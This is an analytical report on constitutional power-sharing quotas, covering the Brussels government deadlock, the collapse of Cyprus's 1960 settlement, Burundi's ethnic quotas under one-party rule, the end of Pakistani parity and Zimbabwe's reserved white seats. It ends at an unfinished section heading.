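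PS refused to govern with N-VA, which had two of the 17 Dutch-language seats. The Flemish liberals long refused to join without N-VA, which they wanted as an ally on the budget. Most parties would not work with the far right, the far left or Team Fouad Ahidar, which together had won six seats. Once N-VA was excluded too, the remaining parties had exactly nine seats, the minimum for a majority, so they could not replace a party that held out.

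Brussels Signal's *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock* (2026) reports that the coalition's French-speaking parties held 46 of the 72 French-language seats. Those 46 were also a majority of all 89 seats. Without the double-majority rule, MR, PS and the centrist party Les Engagés could have governed Brussels by February 2026 with no Dutch-speaking party. The rule helped to delay the government, but it also kept the Dutch-speaking minority in it, as Flemish politicians had wanted.

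The double majority was one obstacle, but MR and PS also disagreed about public spending, and late in 2025 MR tried and failed to form a coalition without PS. Euronews' *Brussels government reaches coalition agreement after 600-day deadlock* (2026) identifies the need for a majority in both groups as a complication, and the arithmetic supports this. The Brussels Times' *Brussels, a love story* argues that a system meant to protect Dutch speakers ended up rewarding stalemate. The system rewarded particular parties more than Dutch speakers in general, since Dutch-speaking residents went without a full government for as long as everyone else.

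The outgoing ministers stayed in office as caretakers with provisional budgets, which let them continue existing spending but made new decisions difficult. The region's deficit was 1.6 billion euros in 2025. Dethier (2026), in *Le gouvernement bruxellois tient son budget 2027*, reported in October that the new government planned to reduce it to 719 million in 2027. Brussels already had serious deficits before the 2024 election, but the deadlock postponed the cuts by well over a year.

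The two language groups were also not treated quite equally, despite having equal numbers of ministers. The government published its coalition agreement in French six days before the Dutch version, according to The Brussels Times' *Dutch-language Brussels government deal now available* (2026).

Delays in forming a federal government have done less damage than their length suggests. During the 2010–2011 delay, the regions and communities continued to run schools, transport and most local services, and the caretaker federal government joined the air campaign in Libya with parliament's approval. Long delays can also occur without language groups. The Netherlands, which has many parties but no ethnic or linguistic quotas, took 299 days to form a government in 2021 and 2022.

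### How much of the peace comes from the rules

Going 541 days without a government is much less harmful than a civil war, but it is far from clear that the rules prevented a civil war in Belgium. The two language groups had lived together for 140 years before the constitution required equal numbers of ministers, and language disputes had caused very few deaths.

Belgium came close to serious violence in 1950 over whether King Leopold III should resume the throne after his conduct during the German occupation. About 58 per cent of voters supported him in a referendum, with 72 per cent in Flanders but only 42 per cent in Wallonia. When he returned, strikes and sabotage spread through Wallonia, and police shot dead four people near Liège. Leopold then handed his powers to his son. This is good evidence that a national majority could not safely override one of the two communities on a major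 issue. But this was twenty years before the 1970 reform, and politicians backed down without a formal veto forcing them to.

Belgium transformed its state in 1970 almost without bloodshed. Reuchamps writes that there was none, but in September of that year Jacques Georgin, a member of a French-speaking party, died after Flemish militants attacked him while he was putting up posters in Brussels. Neither side responded with a campaign of killing, and neither had a large armed movement that could have carried one out.

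Separate territories probably explain more than the equal cabinet does. Most Belgians live in an area with one official language, send their children to schools in that language and rarely depend on officials from the other group. Brussels has two official languages and no history of communal war, so the introduction to a publication on the Flemish suburbs by Hendrik Vuye, a constitutional lawyer, goes too far in describing the division into language areas as the only way for Belgians to live together. But the fixed border ended the contest for territory in most of the country. The remaining disputes were concentrated in Brussels, its suburbs and a few border villages.

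Devolution left the two language groups with fewer subjects to dispute at the federal level. Veny and Warnez describe how the communities gained powers over culture, then health and personal assistance, then education in 1988 and family allowances in the most recent reform. Each transfer took a subject away from the federal cabinet. French speakers still have half of the ministers, but those ministers have lost a good part of their work. Some Flemish politicians want to continue until the federal state does almost nothing, which would make an equal share of its power worth very little.

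Wealth also helped, although its effect is harder to separate from other causes. Belgium could afford duplicate institutions, and governments often settled language disputes by giving money to both sides. Wallonia was the industrial centre until its coal and steel declined, and Flanders has been richer since the 1960s. Flemish nationalists complain about the money that flows south through taxes and social security, but they usually respond by seeking more autonomy or independence through elections.

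Brussels offers a rough way to separate these explanations, because it is rich by European standards but its language groups live side by side, without separate territories. It has also remained peaceful, which suggests that peace does not require a fixed border. But it has had the longest deadlock, probably because the Dutch-speaking parties have a veto over the government and the two groups have fewer subjects they can divide between them. Separate schools and cultural institutions help, but the groups share the region's budget, roads and police.

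The design of the federal vetoes also helps the federal state legislate once it has a government. Belgium limits its double majority to a list of subjects and its alarm bell to one use per bill, so a party that loses an ordinary vote on taxes or pensions generally has to accept the result. In Bosnia, by contrast, three delegates can stop a whole chamber by staying away.

However, Belgium is a weak test of whether a fixed share can survive a large change in population. Equal numbers of ministers would have given each French speaker a relative weight of about 1.4 based on the 1846 census, compared with about 1.5 based on recent estimates. The Dutch-speaking share of Brussels fell from a majority to a small minority, but most of that happened before 1970, and negotiators designed the guarantees for a minority that was already small. Neither group has yet had to honour an equal share while the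 other shrank to a fraction of its size at the time of the agreement.

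## Cyprus and Burundi: small minorities given large shares

Cyprus in 1960 and Burundi in 2005 adopted constitutions that gave a minority a much larger share of power than its share of the population. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 per cent of the island's population and received 30 per cent of the seats in parliament. Most estimates put Burundi's Tutsi at 14 per cent of the population, and they received 40 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly and half of those in the Senate. The Cypriot settlement collapsed after a little over three years. Burundi's quotas remain in force after 21 years, but one party now holds every elected seat in parliament, including those reserved for Tutsi.

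| Institution | Minority's share of population | Minority's share of posts | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus: House, cabinet and public jobs | 18% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Cyprus: army | 18% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Burundi: Assembly and government | 14% | 40% | 4.1 |
| Burundi: Senate and army | 14% | 50% | 6.1 |

The Burundian weights, which leave out the small Twa minority, are far above the 2.7 for Croats in Bosnia's House of Peoples. They are rough, because Burundi's censuses do not record ethnicity. Most estimates put the Hutu majority at 85 per cent, but Burundi Times' *UN reviews Burundi’s Ethnic Quota System amid progress reports* quotes a UN expert who put it at roughly 80. If Tutsi were 20 per cent of the population, their weight would be 2.7 in the Assembly and 4 in the Senate.

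A Turkish Cypriot's ballot counted about twice as much as a Greek Cypriot's, because each community elected its own members on a separate roll. In Burundi, as in Lebanon, all voters' ballots count equally. Hutu and Tutsi vote for the same party lists, so Hutu voters have most of the say over who the Tutsi members are.

### The Cypriot constitution of 1960

Neither community in Cyprus had asked for independence. In 1955, a Greek Cypriot armed group, EOKA, began fighting British colonial rule to unite the island with Greece. Turkish Cypriots opposed union, and many came to favour partition. Greece and Turkey agreed on an independent republic at Zurich in February 1959, and Britain accepted the plan in London days later. Archbishop Makarios, who led the Greek Cypriots, signed reluctantly and later argued he had no real choice.

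The 1960 constitution divided political offices, public jobs and the army between the Greek and Turkish communities. Article 1, in ICL's *Cyprus > Constitution* (1960), requires a Greek president and a Turkish vice-president. Article 62, in the *Constitution of Cyprus*, gives the House of Representatives fifty members. The Greek community elects 70 per cent of them and the Turkish community 30 per cent, each from its own members. The president chose seven ministers and the vice-president three. Public jobs followed the same 70:30 ratio, while the planned army of 2,000 was to be 60 per cent Greek Cypriot and 40 per cent Turkish Cypriot. Two elected Communal Chambers dealt with education, culture and religion, according to the Cyprus House of Representatives' *Historical review*. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to join one of the two communities, and they chose the Greek one.

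Most laws needed only a simple majority, so the 35 Greek Cypriot members could pass them without any Turkish Cypriot votes. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members voting. If everyone voted, eight Turkish Cypriot members could defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported. The president and vice-president could also each veto laws and decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security.

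The constitution gave Greek Cypriots no lawful way to renegotiate these terms. The "basic articles" contained most of the shares and vetoes, and Article 182 prohibited changing them even if both communities agreed. Other articles could change only if two-thirds of each community's representatives voted for it.

### Four disputes and thirteen amendments

Turkish Cypriots held fewer than 30 per cent of civil service posts at independence, and the leaders had agreed to raise the Turkish Cypriot share to that level within five months. Greek Cypriot officials argued that there were too few qualified Turkish Cypriot candidates. Turkish Cypriots saw this as a refusal to carry out the settlement and challenged many appointments in court.

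Turkish Cypriot members of parliament had no veto over appointments, so they used the one they had over taxes. In 1961, they withheld the votes needed to renew the colonial tax laws, and later the votes needed to pass an income tax, to press for progress on jobs and municipalities. Makarios told officials to keep collecting taxes anyway. Many Greek Cypriots took this as proof that a fifth of the population could stop the state from functioning.

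Greek Cypriot ministers wanted soldiers from both communities to serve in the same army units, and Turkish Cypriots wanted separate ones. In October 1961, Vice-President Fazıl Küçük vetoed the plan for mixed units, and Makarios responded by not creating an army at all. Because there was no army and both communities were already organising secret armed groups, the 40 per cent share of the army protected nobody.

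The municipal dispute led to the collapse of the Supreme Constitutional Court, which was meant to settle such disputes. The constitution provided for separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns, which Greek Cypriots considered wasteful and a step towards partition. The temporary law that kept the separate municipalities going lapsed at the end of 1962. The Turkish Communal Chamber passed its own law to preserve them, while the Greek Cypriot ministers replaced them with appointed boards. In April 1963, the court struck down both measures. The constitution required the court's president to come from outside Cyprus, and the German jurist who held the post, Ernst Forsthoff, resigned the following month.

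On 30 November 1963, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. Some were modest, such as letting the vice-president stand in for an absent president. Others would have abolished the presidential vetoes and the double majorities, merged the municipalities and courts, and reduced the Turkish Cypriots' share of public jobs and the security forces to match their share of the population. Turkish Cypriots would have kept their 15 seats in the House, but could no longer have blocked anything there if the Greek Cypriot members voted together. Britain's high commissioner, Arthur Clark, encouraged Makarios and commented on his drafts, although Britain had guaranteed the articles he wanted to change. Turkey rejected the proposals on 16 December.

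Five days later, Greek Cypriot police stopped a group of Turkish Cypriots in Nicosia. A crowd gathered, and two Turkish Cypriots were shot dead. Fighting between the armed groups spread through the capital and then to other towns and villages. Over the following months it killed more than 500 people, about two-thirds of them Turkish Cypriots. Around 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, a quarter of the community, fled to enclaves.

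### Who broke the settlement

In the usual Greek Cypriot account, foreign powers imposed an unworkable constitution, and Turkish Cypriot leaders made it worse by using their vetoes on unrelated matters. In this account, Makarios proposed amendments, as any president may, and Turkish Cypriot officials then abandoned their posts because they wanted a separate state. Turkish Cypriot leaders also kept ordinary Turkish Cypriots in the enclaves, the account holds, by discouraging them from returning to mixed villages.

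Turkish Cypriots reply that Makarios never meant to honour the settlement and that armed Greek Cypriots drove them out of the government. They point to the Akritas plan, a secret document that a Greek Cypriot newspaper published in 1966. It set out steps to amend the constitution, end the guarantors' right to intervene and then open the way to union with Greece. It also called for force to be used quickly if Turkish Cypriots resisted. Greek Cypriots dispute how far the document reflected government policy, but members of an organisation led by the interior minister wrote it.

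There is evidence for parts of both accounts. Turkish Cypriot leaders had also drawn up plans for separation, and UN reports from 1964 and 1965 describe them discouraging returns. But they were trying to keep, or at worst to exploit, rights that the constitution gave them, while Makarios wanted to remove those rights. The claim that Turkish Cypriots simply walked out also fits badly with events in July 1965, when their members asked to return to the House. Its Greek Cypriot president, Glafcos Clerides, told them that they would have to accept the laws passed in their absence and the end of the double majorities, which had given them a veto.

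### The Treaty of Guarantee

In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus and the "state of affairs" that the basic articles had established. The treaty also prohibited both partition and union with another country. If anyone broke it, the three were to consult, and if they could not act together, each could act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. A companion treaty stationed 950 Greek and 650 Turkish soldiers on the island.

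The treaty gave the guarantors no role in the disputes over jobs, taxes and municipalities, and no way to impose a compromise short of intervention. Greece and Turkey each supported their own community, so they were unlikely to agree on who had broken the terms. At the end of December 1963, Turkish jets flew low over Nicosia and British troops separated the two sides, but neither action restored the shared government. UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964. In June, President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey against an invasion. The United States, an ally of Turkey with no part in the treaty, did more to restrain it than Britain and Greece, the other two guarantors.

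Turkey invaded Cyprus eleven years after the shared government ended. On 15 July 1974, Greece's military regime organised a coup against Makarios and installed a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey landed troops five days later, citing the treaty, and by mid-August held more than a third of the island. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" in the treaty includes military force. Even if it does, Turkey did not restore the 1960 state of affairs. Its army kept the north, most Greek Cypriots there fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state in 1983, which only Turkey recognises, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*.

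The threat of Turkish intervention probably protected Turkish Cypriots from worse violence in 1964, and it made union with Greece too dangerous for Makarios to attempt. But the treaty did very little to keep them in the cabinet.

### The doctrine of necessity

After the fighting began, Greek Cypriots ran the government alone, and in March 1964 the UN Security Council treated them as the government of Cyprus. Under the constitution, they still could not pass tax laws without Turkish Cypriot members. The highest courts also lacked the two foreign judges who were supposed to preside over them. In July 1964, the House merged these courts into a new Supreme Court, although the constitution did not allow this.

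Mustafa Ibrahim and other Turkish Cypriot defendants argued that the new court was unlawful. In November 1964, in *Attorney-General v Ibrahim*, the court upheld the merger under the doctrine of necessity. The judges reasoned that a constitution that has become impossible to follow cannot require the state to collapse. They set four conditions for using the doctrine: the circumstances must be exceptional, there must be no other remedy, the measure must be proportionate, and it must last only as long as the emergency.

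Greek Cypriots used the emergency, which has now lasted 63 years, as the basis for merging the municipalities, abolishing their own Communal Chamber and legislating without double majorities. These changes achieved much of what the thirteen amendments had proposed. The courts accepted the absence of the whole Turkish Cypriot minority as a reason to go on without its consent, whereas a boycott by three delegates can stop Bosnia's House of Peoples.

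Papadopoulos (2016), in *The 1960 Constitution of Cyprus*, reports that a 1985 amendment enlarged the House to 80 seats, 56 Greek Cypriot and 24 Turkish Cypriot, and that the Turkish Cypriot seats have been empty since 1963. The House therefore kept the minority's share at exactly 30 per cent. Article 62 required two-thirds of the Turkish Cypriot members to vote for any enlargement, but none were sitting when the House made this one.

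### Burundi's quotas

Burundi's Tutsi minority had ruled the country through a largely Tutsi army and the party UPRONA, which began excluding Hutu from power soon after independence in 1962. In 1972 the army killed at least 100,000 Hutu. Melchior Ndadaye, a Hutu, won the first free presidential election, in 1993. Tutsi officers assassinated him within months, and a civil war between the army and Hutu rebels followed.

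At talks in Arusha, Tanzania, Hutu parties wanted majority rule and an end to Tutsi control of the army. Tutsi parties feared permanent exclusion, and the 1994 genocide of Tutsi in neighbouring Rwanda had made them fear for their lives as well. Raffoul and Ndayiragije's *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi* sums up the compromise of August 2000 as security for the minority and democracy for the majority. Nelson Mandela, who led the mediation by then, pushed the parties with firm deadlines, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Bye-bye Arusha Accords as Burundi solidifies one-party rule* (2025).

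Burundi's 2005 constitution, which completed the system, required the government and the National Assembly to be 60 per cent Hutu and 40 per cent Tutsi, with three more Assembly seats for the Twa. The Senate, army and police were to be half Hutu and half Tutsi. The president had two vice-presidents from different ethnic groups and parties. No more than two of any three consecutive candidates on a party's list could come from the same group. If the elected members did not match the quotas, the electoral commission appointed extra members.

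The Assembly also needed a two-thirds majority to pass laws, so Tutsi members, with 40 per cent of the seats, could block any law even if a few of them defected. Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023) describe this as a Tutsi veto.

The veto protected Tutsi only if Tutsi members were willing to vote against their own parties on the community's behalf. Before any vote was held, Tutsi negotiators warned that joint lists would elect "unrepresentative Tutsis" and asked for separate Hutu and Tutsi electorates. The Hutu parties refused, and the mediators agreed with them that separate electorates would deepen the division. Croat parties in Bosnia and some Christian parties in Lebanon make much the same complaint about shared electorates.

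The mediators were right about ethnic division. Vandeginste and Raffoul report no large-scale violence between Hutu and Tutsi since 2005. Every party, including former rebels who had stopped fighting two years earlier, presented ethnically mixed lists, and open ethnic appeals largely disappeared from campaigns. By 2020, the two strongest parties both had Tutsi members, although both had grown out of Hutu rebel movements. Exhaustion after a war that killed around 300,000 people surely contributed, but the list rules also gave politicians a practical reason to recruit from both groups.

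### How the ruling party took over the Tutsi seats

The CNDD-FDD, the former Hutu rebel group that won the 2005 election, had not taken part in the Arusha talks. Its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, had said the year before that it was "hostile to quotas". In office, it obeyed the quotas but filled the Tutsi places with its own Tutsi members. It also divided UPRONA, the party with the most Tutsi support, and later banned another party popular with Tutsi.

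It then made sure these members obeyed. Vandeginste and Raffoul trace this to a Constitutional Court ruling of June 2008 and a change to the electoral law in 2009, after which members who defied their party lost their seats. Votes in parliament are not secret, so a Tutsi member of the ruling party who votes against it to protect Tutsi can expect to lose the seat the quota created.

These changes ended the Tutsi veto years before anyone removed it from the constitution. In 2005, the CNDD-FDD had 64 of the 118 seats in the Assembly and needed other parties to reach two-thirds. In 2010, after much of the opposition boycotted the election because of intimidation, it won 81 of 106 seats, or 76 per cent, and no longer needed them. After the 2020 election, 39 of its 86 members were Tutsi. The 40 per cent quota gives the 123-member Assembly about 48 Tutsi members, so the ruling party supplied roughly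 four in five of them.

Real decisions moved to places the quotas did not cover. According to Vandeginste and Raffoul, an informal group of Hutu generals who had fought in the war directs the party. The quotas count all ministers equally, so the party gave most of the influential ministries to Hutu loyalists. The party's youth wing, the Imbonerakure, has no quotas, and part of it became a militia.

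Outside politics, the quotas also limit how many public jobs Tutsi can hold. An inquiry by the Burundian Senate (2023) found that none of the public bodies it visited met the required balance. In the central offices of the justice ministry, only 31 per cent of the lowest-grade staff were Hutu. At the national tea office, Tutsi held 49 per cent of management posts and 65 per cent of the lowest-grade ones, well above their 40 per cent limit. But at the interior ministry, they held only 18 per cent of the lowest-grade jobs. Tutsi had much better access to education before the war, and some would lose their positions if the quota were applied strictly.

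### The 2015 crisis and the 2018 constitution

In April 2015, Nkurunziza announced that he would seek a third term, although the Arusha agreement allowed only two. Police shot demonstrators, part of the army attempted a coup in May, and hundreds of thousands of people eventually fled the country. Some ruling-party leaders again made ethnic appeals, and some in the opposition warned of genocide. But Hutu and Tutsi were on both sides, and the general who led the coup was Hutu. Raffoul and Ndayiragije find that ethnic appeals failed to win over the population. The crisis badly damaged the army, where many Tutsi officers from the pre-war force fled or died in the repression that followed.

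Voters approved a new constitution in a referendum in May 2018. It kept most of the ethnic shares, including the Tutsi share of seats in parliament, and extended them to the judiciary, where Tutsi had long been strong. But it removed the two-thirds rule for ordinary laws, under which Tutsi members could have used their seats to block a law. It also removed the guarantee of cabinet posts for other parties and the quotas in the national intelligence service, a service that opponents of the government greatly feared. A prime minister, who could come from any ethnic group, replaced one of the two vice-presidents, and the other's role became ceremonial.

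Article 289 also required the Senate to review within five years whether to keep the quotas. The review opened on 31 July 2023 with hearings around the country. The state news agency ABP (2023) reported that at least three-quarters of the participants in one rural district wanted to keep them. The newspaper Le Renouveau (2023) reported that most of the ministry officials whom the Senate consulted in October also opposed abolition. The Senate's president, however, had argued for appointing people based on competence instead of ethnicity.

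The records conflict on what the senators decided. ABP's *Closing of the ordinary parliamentary session of August 2023* (2023) reported that on 31 October they debated the report at length and postponed it to December. In a speech in mid-2025, the president of the Burundian Senate (2025) claimed that the senators had validated the report that same day, but did not mention a conclusion. The Burundian Senate's (2023) minutes of 6 December refer to public opinion and to maintaining the ethnic balances in government, parliament and the courts. The French wording can mean either that the balances still exist or that they should continue.

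The quotas stayed in place regardless of what the senators recommended. In the Senate election of July 2025, each province still chose one Hutu and one Tutsi, and three Twa senators joined them. Burundi had reduced its provinces from 18 to 5, so the Senate shrank from 39 members to 13. International IDEA's *Ruling party CNDD-FDD secures all seats in Senate election* (2025) counts all 13 as members of the ruling party. The Twa kept their three seats, so a group of about 1 per cent of the population now has 23 per cent of the Senate, a relative weight of about 30. This is the highest weight in any of these countries, but it gives the Twa almost no power.

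In the Assembly election that June, the CNDD-FDD won 96.5 per cent of the vote and every contested seat, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Burundi* (2026). Imbonerakure members stood at polling places and pressured voters. Every elected Tutsi legislator now belongs to the CNDD-FDD, which Hutu generals lead. Removing the quotas would therefore change little about how Burundi makes its laws, though Raffoul and Ndayiragije warn that it could end the practice of mixed parties and frighten many Tutsi.

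### Soldiers, voters and outsiders

The Tutsi negotiators at Arusha represented a community that still commanded the army, which explains how 14 per cent of the population obtained a guaranteed half of it in return for giving up sole control. Turkish Cypriots had no army of their own and depended on Turkey, about 70 kilometres away. Once the plan for a joint force failed, the police answered to a Greek Cypriot minister and Greek Cypriots had more armed men. In Burundi, splitting the army equally made another Tutsi coup like that of 1993 harder, but it also removed the one threat that had made Hutu politicians fear angering the Tutsi. After 2015, the government could purge the officer corps without facing a serious revolt.

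Separate elections gave Turkish Cypriots representatives who would refuse to vote for a tax, and their refusals gave Greek Cypriots a motive to get rid of the system. Because Burundi's Tutsi members were elected on joint lists, they could not refuse the ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, anything important. The quotas have probably lasted in large part because they took some seats from the party's Hutu members but left the party with almost all of its control.

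Foreign governments had a clear legal right to enforce the Cypriot constitution but did not use it. Burundi's settlement had mediators and, for a few years, South African, African Union and UN peacekeepers, but the UN force left at the end of 2006. In December 2015, the African Union proposed to send 5,000 troops. Nkurunziza's government threatened to treat them as invaders, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month. The European Union suspended direct aid to the government in 2016 and resumed it in 2022, when the two-thirds rule was no longer in force.

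Outside pressure is even weaker today. Iwacu's *Le mandat du Rapporteur spécial sur les droits de l’homme au Burundi* (2026) reported that the UN Human Rights Council renewed the mandate of its special rapporteur on Burundi for a year in October 2026, and that the government rejected the decision. The country will elect a president on 3 May 2027. On 1 December, the Constitutional Court kept the best-known opposition leader, Agathon Rwasa, out of the race. Nibitegeka's *Agathon Rwasa* (2026) argues that the courts treated Rwasa as expelled from his party when that meant he lost the party leadership, but not when it would have let him run for president. Rwasa is Hutu, like every president since 2005, and the ethnic quotas do not protect him.

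## Pakistan and Zimbabwe: what followed when fixed shares ended

Pakistan and Zimbabwe both ended a fixed share by changing the law, with very different results. In 1970, Pakistan stopped dividing assembly seats equally between its eastern and western halves, and by the end of 1971 the eastern half had become a separate country after a war. Zimbabwe abolished its reserved seats for whites in 1987, and hardly anyone resisted. The Zimbabwean seats had an agreed minimum term of seven years, while Pakistan's equal division had no end date.

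### Parity between East and West Pakistan

Pakistan began in 1947 as two territories, or wings, about 1,600 kilometres apart, with India between them. The eastern wing had 56 per cent of the people, according to the editor's introduction to the *Memoirs of Huseyn Shaheed Suhrawardy*, a Bengali politician who became prime minister in 1956. But the capital was in the west, and neither the first head of state nor the first prime minister was Bengali. West Pakistanis held most senior posts in the army and the civil service. The government at first recognised only Urdu as the state language, although most Pakistanis spoke Bengali.

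Seats in the first Constituent Assembly were roughly proportional to population. *Institution of Parliament in Pakistan* lists 44 of the 79 seats as East Bengal's, enough for a majority if the eastern members voted together. Western politicians, especially in Punjab, wanted to prevent that. In 1955, a new assembly merged the western provinces into one, West Pakistan, under the One Unit plan. Country Studies' *Collapse of the Parliamentary System* explains that the new province was to have parity with the more populous East. The 1956 constitution provided for a National Assembly of 300 members, 150 from each wing.

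Westerners made up 44 per cent of the population and had half of the seats, so their relative vote weight was about 1.3. French speakers have a larger advantage in Belgium's cabinet.

Bengali leaders accepted parity because they expected it to apply to more than seats. At Murree in July 1955, politicians from both wings agreed on parity in all matters, regional autonomy and two state languages. The East would give up a majority in parliament in return for a claim to half of government jobs and public spending, of which it had far less than half. The 1956 constitution recognised Bengali but did not give the East the autonomy it wanted. Talha and Kiran's *East Pakistan's Demand of Provincial Autonomy and the Six-Point Program, 1949-1966* traces that demand from 1949 through the One Unit debate to the Six Points of Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, leader of the East's main party, the Awami League. The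 Six Points would have limited the central government to defence and foreign affairs and left taxation to the provinces.

Pakistan never held a direct national election under parity. The president abrogated the constitution in October 1958, and General Ayub Khan soon took power. Ayub's 1962 constitution kept equal numbers of assembly members from East and West Pakistan, but local councillors elected them, and the assembly had little power because the president made most of the important decisions.

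Parity also harmed the smaller western provinces, because an equal division between two wings required treating the west as one group. Feldman (1976), in *The End and the Beginning*, describes complaints in Sind, Baluchistan and the North-West Frontier that Punjabis got the best jobs and easiest promotions. In Sind, a new dam irrigated a large area. By 1971, officials had handed over 89 per cent of the land reserved there for the armed forces, but only 68 per cent of the land reserved for local peasants. Ayub's government imprisoned several opponents of One Unit.

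### The 1970 election and the war

Mass protests forced Ayub out in March 1969. In November, his successor, General Yahya Khan, announced that he would dissolve One Unit and hold elections with seats allotted by population. His decree of March 1970, reprinted in Bangladesh on Record's *Legal Framework Order (LFO) 1970*, used the 1961 census to give East Pakistan 162 of the 300 general seats and 7 of the 13 additional seats reserved for women.

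The decree gave western members no double majority or other veto to replace parity. It let the new assembly decide whether to adopt a constitution by simple majority or by a special procedure, so a united East could choose a simple majority and write the constitution alone. The only remaining check was that Yahya could refuse to approve the result, which would dissolve the assembly.

In the December 1970 election, the Awami League won 160 of the 162 general seats in the East and none in the West. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's Pakistan People's Party won a little over 80 of the 138 western seats. Bhutto refused to attend the assembly unless the Awami League compromised on the Six Points. On 1 March 1971, Yahya postponed the assembly, which was due to meet two days later. A general strike followed, and the Awami League took over much of the East's administration.

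Talks failed, and on 25 March the army attacked in Dhaka and arrested Mujib. Estimates of how many people were killed over the next nine months range from several hundred thousand to three million, and about ten million fled to India. India joined the war in December. The Pakistani forces in the East surrendered on the 16th, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

### Whether the end of parity caused the break

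If each wing had kept 150 seats and the Awami League had won the same proportion in the East, it would have had 148 seats, three short of a majority. It could probably have found three votes in the West, where more than a dozen members were independents and six belonged to the National Awami Party, which also wanted provincial autonomy. Before the election, Mujib had expected to need such allies. Feldman thinks this is why Mujib opposed One Unit, since the smaller provinces were more likely to elect potential partners once free of Punjabi influence.

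The generals would therefore probably have faced a Bengali-led majority under parity too. But it would have included some western members, making it harder for Bhutto to argue that one wing was imposing a constitution on the other.

Feldman puts more blame on the end of One Unit, which he calls the biggest political disaster in Pakistan before 1971. He thinks it encouraged regional demands of every kind. Riots between Sindhis and other groups in January 1970, after Yahya had announced his decision, give this view some support. But the East's demands were much older. In a passage reproduced in Songramer Notebook, Suhrawardy, who died in 1963, recorded Mujib's doubts that national unity would solve the East's problems.

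Parity mostly hid the conflict. The East kept demanding autonomy, the army kept ruling, and no direct election forced a decision between them. Ending parity probably made the army's refusal more likely, because it removed the West's last formal protection in parliament. But the officers who refused had governed without a freely elected parliament since 1958, and they would have had much the same reasons to reject the Six Points if the Awami League had won 148 seats.

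The same problem soon reappeared in what was left of Pakistan, where Punjab had more people than the other provinces combined. The 1973 constitution still allocated seats in the lower house by population but gave every province the same number of seats in a new Senate.

### The Lancaster House seats

Zimbabwe was formerly Rhodesia, a British colony whose white government under Ian Smith declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. A guerrilla war followed. In 1978, Smith agreed on a new constitution with some black leaders. It reserved 28 of the 100 Assembly seats for whites and required 78 votes to change its entrenched clauses, according to *White supremacy confirmed*. The other 72 members therefore needed the votes of at least six white members to change those clauses.

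The guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, rejected this constitution and continued the war. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, also criticised the white veto in August 1979, but she supported guaranteed seats for minorities "during a certain minimum period", as The Herald's *Thatcher attacks ‘white veto’ powers* (1979) reported. Britain then brought all sides to Lancaster House in London. The conference's report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), records their agreement.

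White, Asian and mixed-race voters would together elect 20 of the 100 Assembly members, and those 20 would choose 10 of the 40 senators. All other voters would elect the remaining 80 Assembly members on what the agreement called the Common Voters Roll, although it was a second separate roll, since white voters could not use it.

Most constitutional amendments needed 70 votes in the Assembly, so the white members needed at least eleven others to block one. For the first seven years, changing the white seats required a unanimous vote, so any single member could block it. After that, 70 votes would be enough. Without such a vote, the seats would have continued indefinitely.

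Nkomo had opened the Patriotic Front's case by asking whether any group would be able to "hold the rest of the people of Zimbabwe hostage". He and Mugabe accepted the white seats partly because Britain could have left them out and recognised the government of Bishop Abel Muzorewa, who had become prime minister under the 1978 constitution and accepted the British draft on 5 October. The neighbouring states that sheltered the guerrillas also wanted the war to end. *Lancaster House 1979* records that a week after Muzorewa accepted the draft, Lord Carrington, the conference chairman, suspended the talks but privately indicated that Britain would help pay for land reform.

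A note circulated at the United Nations in 1979 put whites at about 3 per cent of the population. With a fifth of the seats, their votes had about 8 times the weight of other votes. Many whites then emigrated. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites' Role* put them at under 2 per cent, which gives more than 12 times the weight, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status* put them at 1 per cent, which gives about 25 times. The real weights were slightly lower because Asian and mixed-race voters shared the seats.

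| Assembly seats | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| ZANU-PF (Mugabe) | 57 | 64 |
| ZAPU (Nkomo) | 20 | 15 |
| Other parties on the common roll | 3 | 1 |
| Smith's party, white roll | 20 | 15 |
| Other white-roll members | 0 | 5 |

ZANU-PF had a majority of the whole Assembly after both elections, so the white members had no power over ordinary laws. Mugabe still appointed two whites to his first cabinet, including the farmers' leader Denis Norman as agriculture minister. He needed commercial farmers, who produced much of the country's food and exports. Whites probably had more influence through their farms and businesses than through their seats.

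The separate roll may even have harmed white Zimbabweans. White candidates had no reason to seek black support, and in 1985 most white voters again chose Smith's party. Mugabe took this as evidence that they had not accepted the new order, and he dropped Norman from the cabinet. Electing a white-roll member that year took about 1,700 votes, while electing any other member took about 36,000. That difference would have been hard to defend even if Smith had lost.

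ZAPU's supporters, another minority, were in more danger than whites. Between 1983 and 1987, government forces killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland and neighbouring areas, where ZAPU had most of its support. ZAPU had won as many seats as the whites in 1980, but those seats did not protect its supporters.

### Abolition in 1987

The seven years ended in April 1987, and on 21 August the Assembly voted to abolish the white seats. The Herald's *Key milestones in Zim's legislature* gives the result as 78 to zero. According to The Christian Science Monitor, four white independents voted in favour, while Smith's old party supported the change but abstained in the final vote. The amendment took effect a month later, and white voters joined the common roll.

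White politicians objected more to how the empty seats would be filled. Until the 1990 election, the 80 remaining members of the Assembly would fill them, so ZANU-PF could choose who took them. An analyst in The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe ready to end reserved seats for whites* had predicted that the party could "select" its white opposition. Parliament elected several whites that October, but ZANU-PF had nominated them, and they depended on the party much as Burundi's Tutsi members depend on theirs.

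### The ten-year protection of land

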